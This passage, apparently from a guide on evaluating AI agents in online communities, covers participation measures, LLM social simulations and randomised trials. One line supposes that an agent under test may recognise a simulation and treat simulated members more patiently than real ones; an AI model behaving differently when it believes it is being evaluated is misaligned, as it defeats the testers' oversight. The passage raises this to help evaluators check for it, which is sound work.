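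In the second experiment's survey, people in groups with the bot rated their discussion 0.12 to 0.20 standard deviations lower on whether everyone had a balanced opportunity to contribute. This held whether the bot was presented as a moderator or a participant, and with or without an AI label. The effect did not appear in the first experiment, so it may not be robust. A bot that keeps raising new points in a ten-minute discussion could plausibly leave people feeling that they have less room to contribute.

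Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) tested AI tools that help people write in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*. They put 680 Americans into groups of five, which discussed three topics for ten minutes each. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four tools: a chat assistant, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or conversation starters. The researchers measured how equally group members took part by using normalised entropy, which is 1 when all five people write the same number of comments and 0 when one person writes them all.

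Only the conversation starters made participation noticeably more equal, and only they significantly raised the chance that a comment got a reply. But people in those groups found the comments less informative and of lower quality than people in groups without AI did, and they gave lower ratings to the replies they received. Møller and colleagues also report a spillover, in which the conversation got worse even among people who weren't using the tools. So more people spoke, but what they said seems to have been valued less. An evaluator who measured only entropy would have missed this and concluded that the groups had become more inclusive.

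Measuring influence directly takes more work. An evaluator can count how often the group adopts each member's proposals, or see whose wording the others move towards, as in the tangram experiment. Asking members whether they feel heard is easier, but their answers can differ from the counts. In the Thanksgiving threads, students with persona agents were the most likely to get a reply, but felt no more heard than students in the threads without AI.

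### Results by subgroup

Evaluators should calculate each measure separately for the people most at risk of exclusion, because an average over the whole group can hide the exclusion of a few members. On the gardening forum, those most at risk might be newcomers, older members and people writing in a second language.

Testers also have to choose the right level at which to compare groups. American regulators treat a hiring process as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Across all the pymetrics data, the algorithms passed 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions had received more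 than a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Similarly, an agent that runs on 500 forums could look fair overall and still drive a group away from 50 of them.

A bias that an auditor might tolerate in one model can also become more serious when all the models acting as gatekeepers lean the same way. The ten finished models that Bone and colleagues tested were 3.6 percentage points less likely than their base versions to choose an older applicant. Of the older applicants, 20.1% received rejections from at least nine of the ten models, compared with 14.5% of the younger ones.

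Exclusion is hard to measure when a group has few members. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, and many forums don't have 30 members over 70. If six people over 70 joined a forum this year and two have left, the evaluator can't tell much from the percentage, and would do better to pool data from several forums or ask the two why they left.

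Developers could use agents to speak for missing members, as Chakraborty and colleagues did in their simulations. In the technology discussions, where they estimate that women had written only 3% of the comments, they gave female personas 80% of the turns. The range of ideas didn't widen, but the subjects changed, with more about caregiving, usability and unnoticed maintenance work. This could help show what a discussion lacks. But on a real forum, women's share of the comments would still be 3%, or lower if the agents' comments were counted.

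## Simulated communities as a test

A simulated forum lets evaluators compare what happens with and without the agent, whereas on a real forum they can observe only one of the two. The simulation also has no real members to harm, and evaluators can rerun the same six months as often as the budget allows. But the results are useful only if the simulated members respond to the agent, and to each other, somewhat as real gardeners would.

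### A rule for changing minds

Social scientists simulated communities long before chatbots existed. In an agent-based simulation, each simulated person follows a fixed rule, and the researcher observes what happens to the group. (In that field, "agent" means any simulated person. Below, the simulated people are "members", and "the agent" is the AI system under test.)

One such rule is bounded confidence, which assumes that people are influenced only by those whose opinions are already fairly close to their own. Each member's opinion is a number from 0 to 1. When members *i* and *j* meet, nothing happens if their opinions are more than a distance ε apart. Otherwise each moves part of the way towards the other:

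If |xᵢ − xⱼ| ≤ ε, then xᵢ becomes xᵢ + μ(xⱼ − xᵢ), and likewise for xⱼ

Suppose one camp on the forum is at 0.3 on the peat question and the other at 0.7, with ε = 0.25 and μ = ½. The camps are 0.4 apart, so members of opposite camps can meet every day for years without changing their minds. Now add an agent that always argues for 0.5 and never moves. It is only 0.2 from each camp. After every member has met it once, the camps are at 0.4 and 0.6. They are now 0.2 apart, so when members of opposite camps meet, both move to 0.5.

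A test of a single conversation would show that the agent shifts a person's opinion by 0.1, but not that this shift brings the camps close enough to converge on their own.

The result depends heavily on the agent's position and on ε, though. If the agent argues for 0.44 instead of 0.5, it is 0.26 from the upper camp and can't influence it. It can pull the lower camp up to 0.44, but the camps are still 0.26 apart and never merge. If ε is 0.15, even an agent at 0.5 influences nobody. No evaluator knows the forum's ε, and it probably differs from one gardener to the next. The simulation shows that a moderate agent could end the division and that the outcome depends on how much disagreement people will tolerate, but it can't predict what will happen on this forum.

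The rule also treats an opinion as a number, so a courteous agent and an insulting one would have identical effects if both argued for 0.5. An evaluator couldn't use this kind of simulation to choose between them.

### From rules to language models

In 2020, Facebook's engineers described a more realistic system called web-enabled simulation (WES). Their bots acted on the platform's real software but couldn't reach real users. A bot playing a scammer might search for bots playing victims, while the engineers looked for software changes that would make the search harder. The simulated people were still fairly simple, though.

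*Social Simulacra*, a 2022 paper by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, presented an early generative simulation, meaning one whose members are played by language models. A designer described a planned community, its rules and some typical members, and GPT-3 filled it with posts and replies, including some from trolls. The designer could then change a rule and see what sort of posts appeared.

Newer simulations also let members act repeatedly and remember what they have seen. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, ran one with 13,835 members, who read feeds of real posts and could like, comment, repost or follow.

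### Running the test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an agent that welcomes newcomers to the gardening forum makes them more likely to stay. The evaluator starts by writing a persona for each member, such as a retired teacher who grows vegetables on heavy clay, reads the forum most evenings and rarely posts. Many researchers build personas from surveys. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) took ages, incomes, religions and political views from a survey of American voters, then had a language model add occupations and hobbies.

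The next step is to set the platform's rules, which determine when each user is active, what they see and what they can do. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, the software picked a user at random at each step and showed them ten posts, half from accounts they followed and half from popular accounts they didn't. The user could write about a news story, repost something or follow somebody.

Before adding the agent, the evaluator should check that the simulated forum works without it. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, describe doing this for a simulated street whose households could move away. By reading the logs, they discovered that the software had ignored some households' decisions to move. When households could do any number of activities per turn, they mostly chatted and did chores, and they decided to move in only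 one of six runs. When each household had to pick a single action, some decided to move in all six. The same problem could ruin a test on the forum, because the evaluator can't find out whether the agent drives newcomers away if simulated newcomers never leave.

The evaluator then runs matched worlds. Both have the same personas, starting posts, schedule and underlying model, but only one has the agent. After that, the evaluator repeats the comparison with new random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events such as who logs in when. Here are made-up results for four pairs:

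| Pair | Newcomers who stay, without the agent | With the agent | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 17% | −3 |
| 2 | 35% | 31% | −4 |
| 3 | 28% | 27% | −1 |
| 4 | 41% | 37% | −4 |
| Average | 31% | 28% | −3 |

Retention varies so much between pairs that comparing the two averages while ignoring the pairing would give a standard error of about 6 points. The differences within pairs vary much less, and their average has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The agent therefore seems to lower retention in this simulation.

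A simulation's result may depend on the model or on a detail of the prompt, so rerunning it with new random seeds isn't enough. Liu and colleagues tested this with a game in which four players could contribute to a shared fund. They added one sentence to every player's profile, such as "You do not like ending a period with less than the others got", and compared the result with a matched game without it. Each sentence had 26 wordings with the same meaning. Half the wordings of the sentence quoted here raised contributions, and the other half lowered them. A sentence about contributing as much as one expects from others raised the frequency of contributions by 12 percentage points when it came at the end of the profile, but by only about 4 when it came near the beginning.

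The number of comparisons an evaluator needs depends on the question. Liu and colleagues tested five such sentences in 268 matched configurations, each with its own combination of model and wordings. Random samples of four configurations were nearly always enough to identify the sentence with the strongest effect. But samples of 40 gave the same conclusions as the full set on all five sentences only 80% of the time, mostly because one of the effects was close to zero. An evaluator who hopes to show that an agent has no harmful effect therefore needs more comparisons than one looking for the strongest effect.

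The logs can also show when an effect begins. In another of Liu and colleagues' games, players changed tables every round and saw what their previous table had contributed. A sentence about copying other people raised contributions from the first round, before anyone had seen what others did, so the increase didn't begin with cooperation spreading from table to table. Similarly, if simulated gardeners stop greeting newcomers before the agent has greeted any, the agent's greetings can't be the cause. The gardeners may have stopped because the prompt mentioned that the forum now has a welcoming agent.

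### From the simulated forum to the real one

An evaluator who gets the results in the table will want to conclude that the agent would drive away real newcomers. The argument goes like this:

1. In the simulation, adding the agent lowers retention, and this holds across seeds, models and wordings.
2. It does so because of how members respond to the agent and to each other, and the instructions didn't already contain the result.
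3. Real members would respond in much the same way.
4. The simulated forum resembles the real one in anything else the effect depends on, such as who writes most of the posts.
5. So the agent would lower retention on the real forum, by a similar amount.

An evaluator can establish the first premise through simulation alone, given enough runs. The other two are harder to establish, and researchers have recently found problems with all three.

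### Instructions that contain the result

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 simulation studies from 350 papers against the six requirements its name stands for. Members should have varied profiles, interact with each other, and remember what happened. The instructions should not push members towards a result (minimal control), and members should not be able to tell what the experiment is about (unawareness). Researchers should compare the results with data on real people, not just with a theory (realism). In the September 2026 version, only 14 of the 576 studies met all six.

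To test unawareness, the auditors gave each study's instructions to six recent models and asked what the simulation was for. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases. In a pilot with older models and 39 papers, the figure was 50.8%, so better models may make the problem worse. But a model that can identify the experiment when asked won't necessarily think about it while playing its role. The auditors have some evidence that recognition matters. When they reran a simulation of friendships and enmities in a form that made the theory behind it harder to recognise, the share of relationships that fitted the theory fell by 26 percentage points.

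The six models also classified 50.6% of the prompts as steering members towards a result. This figure is rougher, because one model flagged 72% of the prompts and another only 27%. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models' agreement with human judgments was moderate on average. The models often flagged personality traits, which human experts consider a normal part of a persona.

The auditors then reproduced five experiments after fixing the problems they had found.

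| Experiment | What the auditors changed | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Members who believed the news fell from 56% to 33% |
| Friends and enemies | Made members infer relationships from conversation | Relationships that fitted the theory fell from 61% to 34% |
| Telephone game | Removed an instruction to pass messages on accurately | Messages lost their meaning faster |
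| Following the crowd | Replaced a count of other people's answers with a discussion | Members changed their answers less often |
| Growth of a social network | Hid how many friends each member had | A few members still became much more popular than the rest |

According to the paper's abstract, the original effects "often vanish or reverse". That overstates these results, in which four effects mostly got weaker and one survived. The auditors also picked experiments that broke their rules, so the table doesn't show how a typical study would fare. Still, one sentence in a prompt accounted for about two fifths of the belief in fake news, which is a lot for an effect that was supposed to emerge from members' interactions.

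Comparing matched worlds with and without the agent partly protects an evaluator from biases written into the personas. If every gardener's persona includes confirmation bias, the bias is present in both worlds, and much of its influence may cancel out. The influence of a persona instruction won't cancel if it affects how members treat the agent. Writing "you dislike talking to machines" into a persona comes close to deciding in advance that an agent will drive people away.

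The agent under test may also recognise that it is in a simulation and be more patient with simulated gardeners than with real ones. An evaluator could check for this by comparing the agent's posts in the simulation with its posts in a small real trial.

### Personas that exaggerate

Even personas built from accurate survey answers can produce unrealistic community members. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, tested this with Larooij and Törnberg's simulation. Each persona listed the groups and politicians the person loved or hated, the party they identified with and how they had voted. The researchers removed these three parts one after another and kept the rest, including whether the person was liberal or conservative and which problems they cared about.

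With full personas, members followed almost nobody from the other party. Removing the love and hate lines had little effect. Removing party identity as well sharply increased cross-party links, bringing them close to the levels in real Twitter networks. The platform and the model stayed the same throughout.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that surveys are a poor source of instructions for simulated members. People answer survey questions about every topic, including topics they hardly ever think about. Putting "You are a strong Democrat" in the prompt affects every decision the model makes, whereas a real strong Democrat may spend most evenings reading about things other than politics. To test whether other interests would reduce political division, the researchers told half the members that they loved soccer and half that they hated it. Political division stayed the same. When the researchers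 removed the political lines from the prompts, members began to divide over soccer instead.

Deleting lines never made the simulation match reality on every measure. Removing the love and hate lines made members' feelings about the parties match the survey but left the network segregated. Among US state legislators on Twitter, 21.5% of links are cross-party. Simulated Republicans came close to that share with two layers removed, but Democrats did so only with all three removed. By then, their feelings about the parties were milder than those of the people they were based on. The real networks are also imperfect targets because one consists of politicians and the other of people who follow politicians.

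These results matter for Larooij and Törnberg's conclusion that social media's problems may be built into its basic structure. They had tried six changes to their platform, each in an extreme form, to see whether any would cure its problems. A feed that favoured posts showing empathy and reasoning reduced segregation the most, raising the share of links between political groups from about 8% to 13%, but it also concentrated attention on fewer accounts. A chronological feed spread attention much more evenly, lowering the Gini coefficient for followers from 0.83 to 0.51, but it made extreme users relatively more influential.

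But the simulated users may have stayed apart because their personas told them whom to hate and which side they were on. If so, a better feed had little chance of bringing them together. Michailidis and colleagues tried only two types of feed with the reduced personas, so nobody knows how all six changes would have performed with them. The trade-offs may well hold, particularly the effect of a chronological feed on inequality, which doesn't obviously depend on anyone's politics, but the claim that none of the changes works very well is more doubtful.

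### Members that polarise and members that compromise

Simulations can also produce effects in opposite directions. Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, simulated a network of thousands of language models that formed connections and talked about politics. The models became polarised in ways that resembled human polarisation.

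Liu and colleagues did not get this result with small simulated groups. They gave four members opinions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3 and had them discuss a question until they agreed. In the human experiment that inspired this, discussion had pushed groups further in the direction they already favoured. The simulated groups instead moved towards the centre, by 0.58 points in preliminary runs and by an average of only 0.09 points in the 24 main runs. Telling members to say what they really thought more than doubled the amount of discussion, but the groups still settled near the middle.

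Both results could be correct for their own setting. Four members who have to reach agreement have a reason to compromise, while members of a large network can talk mainly to people who agree with them. This difference is a problem for an evaluator testing whether an agent will divide a forum, because a simulation built like the small groups may make almost any agent look harmless, and one built like the network may start out so divided that a harmful agent can't make it much worse.

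Models are often too agreeable unless a persona makes them less so. In the PIMMUR audit, simulated members worked out their relationships through conversation, and a member who was friends with two people who were enemies of each other usually kept both friendships. This agreeableness could easily hide exclusion, because a simulated newcomer might thank everyone and keep posting after a cold reply that could drive a real newcomer away.

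### Comparing a simulation with a real forum

A simulated forum can be checked against the real one. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) did this for a technology forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit. They ran a 30-day simulation 30 times and compared the runs with 30 separate 30-day periods from the forum's history. To get realistic arguments, they used a model without the usual safety training, because ordinary models tend to be polite and seek agreement.

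| Measure | Simulation | Real forum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users per 30 days | 610 | 591 |
| New threads | 593 | 569 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Threads started by the most active 1% of users | 5% | 30% |
| Users in the forum's well-connected core, as a share of the main network | 20% | 5% |
| Average toxicity of opening posts, from 0 to 1 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The first two rows match well, but Tomašević and colleagues had set the rates of activity and turnover using data from the same forum. The lower rows are a better test, and the simulation did worse on them. A handful of people started nearly a third of the threads on the real forum, but the simulation had no such group, partly because the software limited how much each member could do at a time.

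That difference could change the result of a test. Suppose the gardening forum depends on three experts who answer most questions, and they lose interest because an agent answers faster. A simulation that spreads the answers over 60 members would probably not show the damage, even if it had the right number of posts.

A simulation can also match the forum in every respect and still get an agent's effect wrong. To check for this, researchers need to compare the simulated effect of a change with its real effect. Li and colleagues did this for a change to news feeds. An earlier field experiment had raised the share of news among the videos YouTube recommended by 12.0 percentage points, and the share among the videos people watched rose by 16.3 points, a ratio of 1.36. The simulation showed members posts instead of videos and measured likes, comments, reposts and follows. Adding two news posts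 to each feed of 40 produced a ratio of 1.33, and adding four produced 1.11.

Members who chose posts at random would have scored 1, because the share of news among their choices would rise exactly as fast as its share of the feed. Even random choice would therefore have come close to the field experiment's 1.36, so the test was hard to fail. One of these scores, 1.11, is closer to the random score than to the field experiment's.

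Li and colleagues also excluded members who did nothing during the simulation. If each of the five conditions started with about 3,000 members, this removed 18% of those with ordinary feeds but only 4–6% of those who received extra news, so the remaining groups are no longer quite comparable. A test for exclusion would need to focus on the inactive members.

The strongest effect in the simulation came from moving two news posts to the top of the feed, which produced more than four times as much engagement with news as adding four posts in random places. Li and colleagues warn against taking the size of this effect literally, because people scroll through a feed, whereas the model processes all 40 posts as a single text and gives more weight to some parts than others. Even in ordinary feeds, 70% of members' actions involved the first three posts, whatever the posts were about. Such a simulation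 would probably exaggerate the effect of any agent that decides which threads appear at the top of a forum.

The field results were already public when Li and colleagues did their work, so the simulation didn't forecast them. As a stronger test, they recommend publishing a simulation's predictions before running the experiment with people. A developer that already plans to try an agent on real forums could do this with little extra work, by recording the predicted change in each outcome before the trial begins. After a dozen such trials, it would have a fair idea of how often its simulations predict the right direction of change and how far off they are on its size.

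### Sites where every member is an agent

Some social networks consist entirely of AI agents that members of the public set up. These networks are larger and more varied than most research simulations, and no single researcher controls the prompts. On Chirper, people write a short description of a character, and the platform runs it without further input from them. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) collected a year of Chirper data, covering about 70,000 agents and more than 140 million posts.

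Hashemi and Macy (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics in Large Language Model Agents* that agents on Chirper tend to connect with similar agents and to influence one another, as people do, but that their toxic posts follow different patterns from people's.

*Harm in AI-Driven Societies* (Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara, 2026) examines whether toxicity spreads among AI agents. Agents were more likely to write a toxic comment under a toxic post than under other posts. The researchers also report that the chance of a toxic response rises with the number of posts an agent has answered and eventually reaches 100%. If this means the chance of having written at least one toxic comment so far, it would rise even if toxicity didn't spread. An agent with a constant 10% chance of writing a toxic comment each time has an 88% chance of writing at least one in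 20 attempts. The difference between toxic and other posts is better evidence of spread, but it could also arise because agents with aggressive personas seek out aggressive posts. The researchers couldn't rule this out because they couldn't see what each agent had read before it commented.

Moltbook, an agent network modelled on Reddit, allows a more direct comparison with people. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five of its communities with Reddit communities on the same topics over two weeks. The most active 1% of authors wrote 48% of the content on Moltbook, against 13.5% on Reddit. A third of the agents posted in more than one of the five communities, against 0.5% of the Reddit users. The agents' language was also less emotional, and the gap was largest in the community for venting.

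Participation was far more unequal on Moltbook than in the matched human communities, but far less unequal in the simulated Voat forum than in the real one. In both cases, much of the pattern probably comes from settings that people chose, such as how often an agent checks the site, rather than from anything social. Evaluators studying unequal participation shouldn't expect realistic inequality to emerge by itself.

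Sites like these are useful for studying how agents affect each other when they have different owners and run on different models. That will matter more to the gardening forum if many of its members start sending agents to post for them. But neither Chirper nor Moltbook has a matching version without agents, so observers can't measure a group-level effect, and neither site can show how a person would react. Goyal and colleagues also cite research suggesting that only a minority of Moltbook's active agents are autonomous, so some of what looks like agent behaviour may come from their owners.

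### Putting real people among simulated members

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by simulating only part of the community. To study how people respond to polarised surroundings, researchers placed 122 people in a simulated social network where the other users were language models. In a test of the welcoming agent, each volunteer could join a separate copy of the gardening forum as a newcomer, with the agent present in half the copies.

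The volunteers' responses would be real, so the evaluator wouldn't have to assume that a model can accurately simulate how a newcomer feels. Volunteers also can't influence one another, because each has a separate forum. This simplifies the statistics, since a hundred volunteers count as a hundred independent observations but may count as little more than one if they share a forum.

The drawback is that no volunteer's reaction reaches another person. If a volunteer becomes less friendly because of the agent, only language models respond to the change. The design can therefore measure how people respond to an agent in a given kind of community, but if the effect depends on a chain of people responding to each other, every response after the first is still simulated.

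### Finding failures and estimating their size

Anthis, Liu and colleagues defended generative simulation in a 2025 position paper, *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They acknowledge that models are biased, too eager to please and less varied than people, but think these problems can be addressed. They also think simulations are already good enough for pilot studies and exploration. The evidence supports this more modest claim much better than it supports drawing conclusions about real newcomers from simulated ones.

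A simulation can reveal a possible failure without correctly estimating how likely it is. Suppose the members of a simulated gardening community stop greeting newcomers once the agent does it for them. The evaluator can read the logs to see how this happened, judge whether real members might do the same, and plan to count greetings between people in the first real trial. If it turns out to be a false alarm, the developer has lost a little time. Simulations are particularly useful for conditions that would be too risky or expensive to try on people. An evaluator could make 75% of a forum's members agents, or have one agent give bad advice for a year. They could also run hundreds of groups, when the budget for an experiment with people might cover only one.

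A simulation that reveals no problem is much weaker evidence than one that does. A failure may depend on boredom, pride, or decade-old friendships, which simulated personas are unlikely to capture well. A developer shouldn't cancel a real trial because no problems appeared in a simulated forum.

Estimating the size of an effect requires all the premises to be at least roughly true. An evaluator who needs a number should repeat the whole test with different models, several sets of personas and more than one version of the platform's rules, and report every result. If the change in retention is −3 points with one set of personas but ranges from −9 to +2 across all the sets, the evaluator can't even tell whether the agent does harm. The range isn't a confidence interval, because every version may share the same mistake, such as simulated newcomers who are too polite to leave.

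Evaluators can also use a simulation to test their measurements, which requires less realism. They can tell a tenth of the simulated members to stop answering newcomers, then check whether the measures they plan to use on the real forum detect the change. If the share of newcomers who get no reply from a person hardly changes, the evaluators need a better measure, or more forums, before they start a trial with real people.

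## Randomised trials with real groups

A trial with real gardeners measures how people respond to an agent, so evaluators don't have to rely on assumptions about their responses. The trial also needs a fair comparison, which evaluators usually get by choosing at random who has the agent. They first have to decide whether to randomise individual members or whole forums.

Assigning individual members is easier than assigning whole groups, but when members affect one another, comparing users with non-users in the same forum gives a wrong estimate of the agent's effect, as in the earlier example of the agent that helped members write. Recruiting more members makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

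### Assigning whole forums

In cluster randomisation, the evaluator recruits, say, 40 forums and randomly assigns the agent to 20 of them. The trial's results then include members' effects on one another. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, recommend randomising groups when an algorithm works at the level of a hospital or school and can't be limited to chosen individuals. This applies to a moderating agent, which can't remove a post for only half the readers.

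The design assumes that forums don't affect each other. If many gardeners belong to both a forum with the agent and one without it, they may carry habits from the first to the second, which makes the forums more alike and hides part of the effect. Movement between forums can also exaggerate an effect. If ten members leave a forum because of the agent and join a comparison forum, the two differ by 20 members although the agent drove away only ten. Before the draw, evaluators can choose forums that share few members.

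### Varying the agent share

A trial in which forums either have the agent or don't gives no information about what happens when half the members use it. A two-stage design does. Chance first gives each forum an agent share, here the proportion of members who use the agent, and then picks which members get it. These made-up results come from 40 forums, ten at each share:

| Agent share | Weekly posts per user | Weekly posts per non-user | Average for the whole forum |
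| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | – | 5 | 5 |
| 25% | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 50% | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 75% | 5 | 1 | 4 |

At a 25% share, the agent seems harmless because the forum's average is the same as without it. The damage appears only at higher shares. As the forum gets quieter, the gap between users and non-users widens from 2 posts to 4, so an ordinary A/B test would make the agent look better and better.

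The design still assumes that forums are separate, and that a result for randomly chosen users also holds for people who choose the agent themselves after release. The second assumption may be wrong, since the first 25% to adopt the agent might be the forum's busiest posters. Members also have to follow their random assignment. If half of those offered the agent ignore it, only 25% of members use it in a forum assigned a 50% share.

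### Dividing one large network

A large social network may have no separate forums to assign. Researchers can instead use graph clustering, which divides the network into clusters based on records of who talks to whom, with many links inside each cluster and few between them. They then assign the clusters at random.

Suppose 80% of members' exchanges stay inside their cluster, and half the clusters get the agent. Somebody in a cluster with the agent has about 90% of their exchanges with people who also have it (the 80% inside the cluster plus half of the remaining 20%). For somebody in a cluster without it, the figure is about 10%. The trial compares 90% with 10%, but the evaluator wants to compare 100% with 0%. If spillover grows in proportion to these exchanges, the trial measures 80% of it. Randomising individuals would measure none of it, because both groups would have about 50% of their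 exchanges with people who have the agent.

This assumes that the agent's influence travels along the recorded links. Reading without replying leaves no link, and neither does gossip on another site. Larger clusters contain more of the spillover, but there are fewer of them to randomise, so the estimate is less precise.

### The design effect

Members of one forum tend to resemble each other. They read the same threads, have the same moderators and suffer the same bad summer, so the two-hundredth member adds less new information than a stranger would. Statisticians express this loss as the design effect:

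Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of members in each forum, and ρ measures how similar they are, as the share of all variation between people that is due to differences between forums. If ρ is 0, members of a forum are no more alike than strangers, and the trial loses no precision. If ρ is 1, all members of a forum are identical, so the design effect is *m* and each forum provides only as much information as one person.

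With 40 forums of 200 people and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95. Dividing 8,000 people by 10.95 gives about 730, so the trial has roughly the precision of one with 730 unconnected people.

| Trial, with ρ = 0.05 | People | Design effect | Equivalent number of unconnected people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 forums of 200 | 8,000 | 10.95 | 730 |
| 40 forums of 400 | 16,000 | 20.95 | 760 |
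| 80 forums of 200 | 16,000 | 10.95 | 1,460 |
| 40 forums of 20 | 800 | 1.95 | 410 |

Doubling the number of forums doubles the information from the trial, while making each forum twice as large adds almost none. However large the 40 forums are, they can't provide more information than 40/0.05 = 800 unconnected people. A developer with millions of users in a few huge communities may therefore be worse placed to run this kind of trial than one with a few hundred small forums.

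Researchers usually design trials to have an 80% chance of detecting a given effect. By that standard, a trial with 8,000 unconnected people, half of them given the agent, could detect an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations. With the 40 forums, the effect would have to be about 0.21. A trial of that size could detect an effect as large as that of the open persuasion Velez and colleagues measured (0.36), but detecting the effect of their covert persuasion (0.034) would take roughly 1,500 forums of 200 people. The simulated welcoming agent lowered newcomer retention by 3 percentage points. If each of the 40 real forums had 200 newcomers, the 95% interval around the estimate would extend about 7 points either way, so a trial could easily miss a real 3-point fall.

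An evaluator can recover some of the loss with little extra work by comparing each forum with its own past before comparing forums with each other. This removes stable differences, such as one forum having always been chattier than another, which may account for much of ρ. If that reduced ρ from 0.05 to 0.01, the 8,000 members would provide as much information as about 2,700 unconnected people instead of 730. The evaluator can estimate ρ from old logs before the trial, but the estimate may be too low if an agent makes forums become less alike, for instance by starting a feud in one and ending a feud in another.

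Measures that describe a whole forum, such as its segregation or Gini coefficient, give only one number per forum. With 40 forums, the evaluator has 40 observations, however many members the forums have.

Wilder and Zhou argue that researchers owe it to participants to calculate in advance what size of effect a trial can detect, since a trial that is too small wastes their effort. They also recommend publishing the outcome measures and the method of analysis beforehand. A pilot in two or three forums is still worth running to find out whether the agent crashes or whether moderators can tolerate it, but Wilder and Zhou warn against using it to measure the agent's impact.

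### Paid groups and live communities

Recruiting dozens of existing forums is hard, which helps explain why most of the experiments described so far used paid strangers. Researchers can also build new communities for a trial.

| | Paid laboratory group | Community built for a trial | Existing community |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Researchers choose the task, the partners and the agent share | Researchers choose the members, topics and rules | Members and moderators decide most things |
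| Duration | Often minutes | Weeks | Months, if the community agrees |
| Stakes | Mostly money | Money and some interest in the subject | Friendships, reputation and useful answers |
| Leaving | Costs the participant money | May cost the participant money | Free, but members may lose friends |

Laboratory groups are good for testing mechanisms because researchers can set the share of agents in a group, for example at one third, and repeat the session with new people. They can't learn much about exclusion this way, though, because people who are paid to stay for ten minutes will usually put up with being ignored, whereas members of a real community can leave.

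For *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) built six private communities on Reddit and recruited 520 Americans through advertisements, with informed consent, to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. They paid members of two communities $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment, reminded members of another two to stay civil, and did neither in the remaining two. The trial didn't test agents, but an evaluator could use the same design with an agent in place of the payments.

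Payment made participation more equal, though less than one might expect for the money, and the reminders had no detectable effect. Because each member had joined through a survey, the researchers could also study the people who stayed silent. Silent members were more likely than the others to see the discussion as toxic and disrespectful, but among members who posted, those who saw it that way posted more. A forum's logs would have included only the members who posted, who were the people least put off by hostility.

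The trial kept its communities separate, but there were only two for each condition. With an average of 87 members and a ρ of 0.05, the 520 people would provide about as much information as 98 unconnected people, and two communities are too few to show how much similar communities differ by chance. Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that studying people who really interact brings this dependence between members. They chose fewer, larger communities to make the discussions realistic, which is reasonable for a study of participation, but an evaluator who wants to estimate an agent's effect should usually choose more, smaller ones.

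Participants' comments in the trial were also longer and less toxic than nearly 63,000 comments they had written elsewhere on Reddit, which the researchers collected with their permission. If people are on their best behaviour during a trial, there is little hostility for the civility reminders to reduce. A trial of an agent could similarly miss an effect that appears only when people are tired or annoyed.

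### Awards from bots on Reddit

In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) worked in existing communities instead. They randomly assigned 2,442 recent posts and comments from 12 large Reddit communities, on subjects such as books, science and personal finance, to nine conditions. One was a control condition, in which the researchers only observed what happened next. In the other eight, the Reddit user who wrote the post or comment received an award, which cost the researchers a dollar and appeared as a badge under the contribution.

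The award came either from an account that looked human or from one that introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". Either account could say that it liked the author's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or that the author had won a lottery. Only the author could see who had sent the award and why. The bot was a script with fixed messages, much simpler than the agents discussed elsewhere. The researchers considered having GPT-4 write a public comment with each award, but they found its comments too generic and repetitive and worried about annoying people.

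The main outcomes covered the next 12 hours, compared with the author's activity in the week before. Oda and colleagues measured how much recipients wrote and how they wrote it. To assess effects on everyone else, they measured the votes and replies that recipients' new contributions attracted.

None of the awards increased how much recipients wrote. Recipients of the bot's lottery award wrote fewer contributions (p = 0.027) and fewer words in total (p = 0.009) than people who got no award, and their tone was less positive. The only benefit seen in other people's behaviour came from the human-looking account's moral praise. Contributions by people who received it drew more votes than contributions by people who got no award (p = 0.048). Awards also started private conversations, and recipients were more likely to reply to the human-looking account than to the bot.

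These p-values are uncorrected. The researchers had planned to adjust them for the number of comparisons, but didn't because the results were so unexpected. Excluding private messages, the study compared eight kinds of award with no award on nine outcomes, which makes 72 comparisons. If awards had no effect, three or four of these would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance, and the paper reports four. The lottery award's p-value of 0.009 would fail even a correction for only the eight comparisons on total words, which would require a value below about 0.006. The harm from lottery awards is therefore a hypothesis worth testing again. The finding that awards don't make people much more active is more believable, although an earlier Reddit experiment with anonymous awards and larger groups did find a benefit. Reddit has changed its award system since then.

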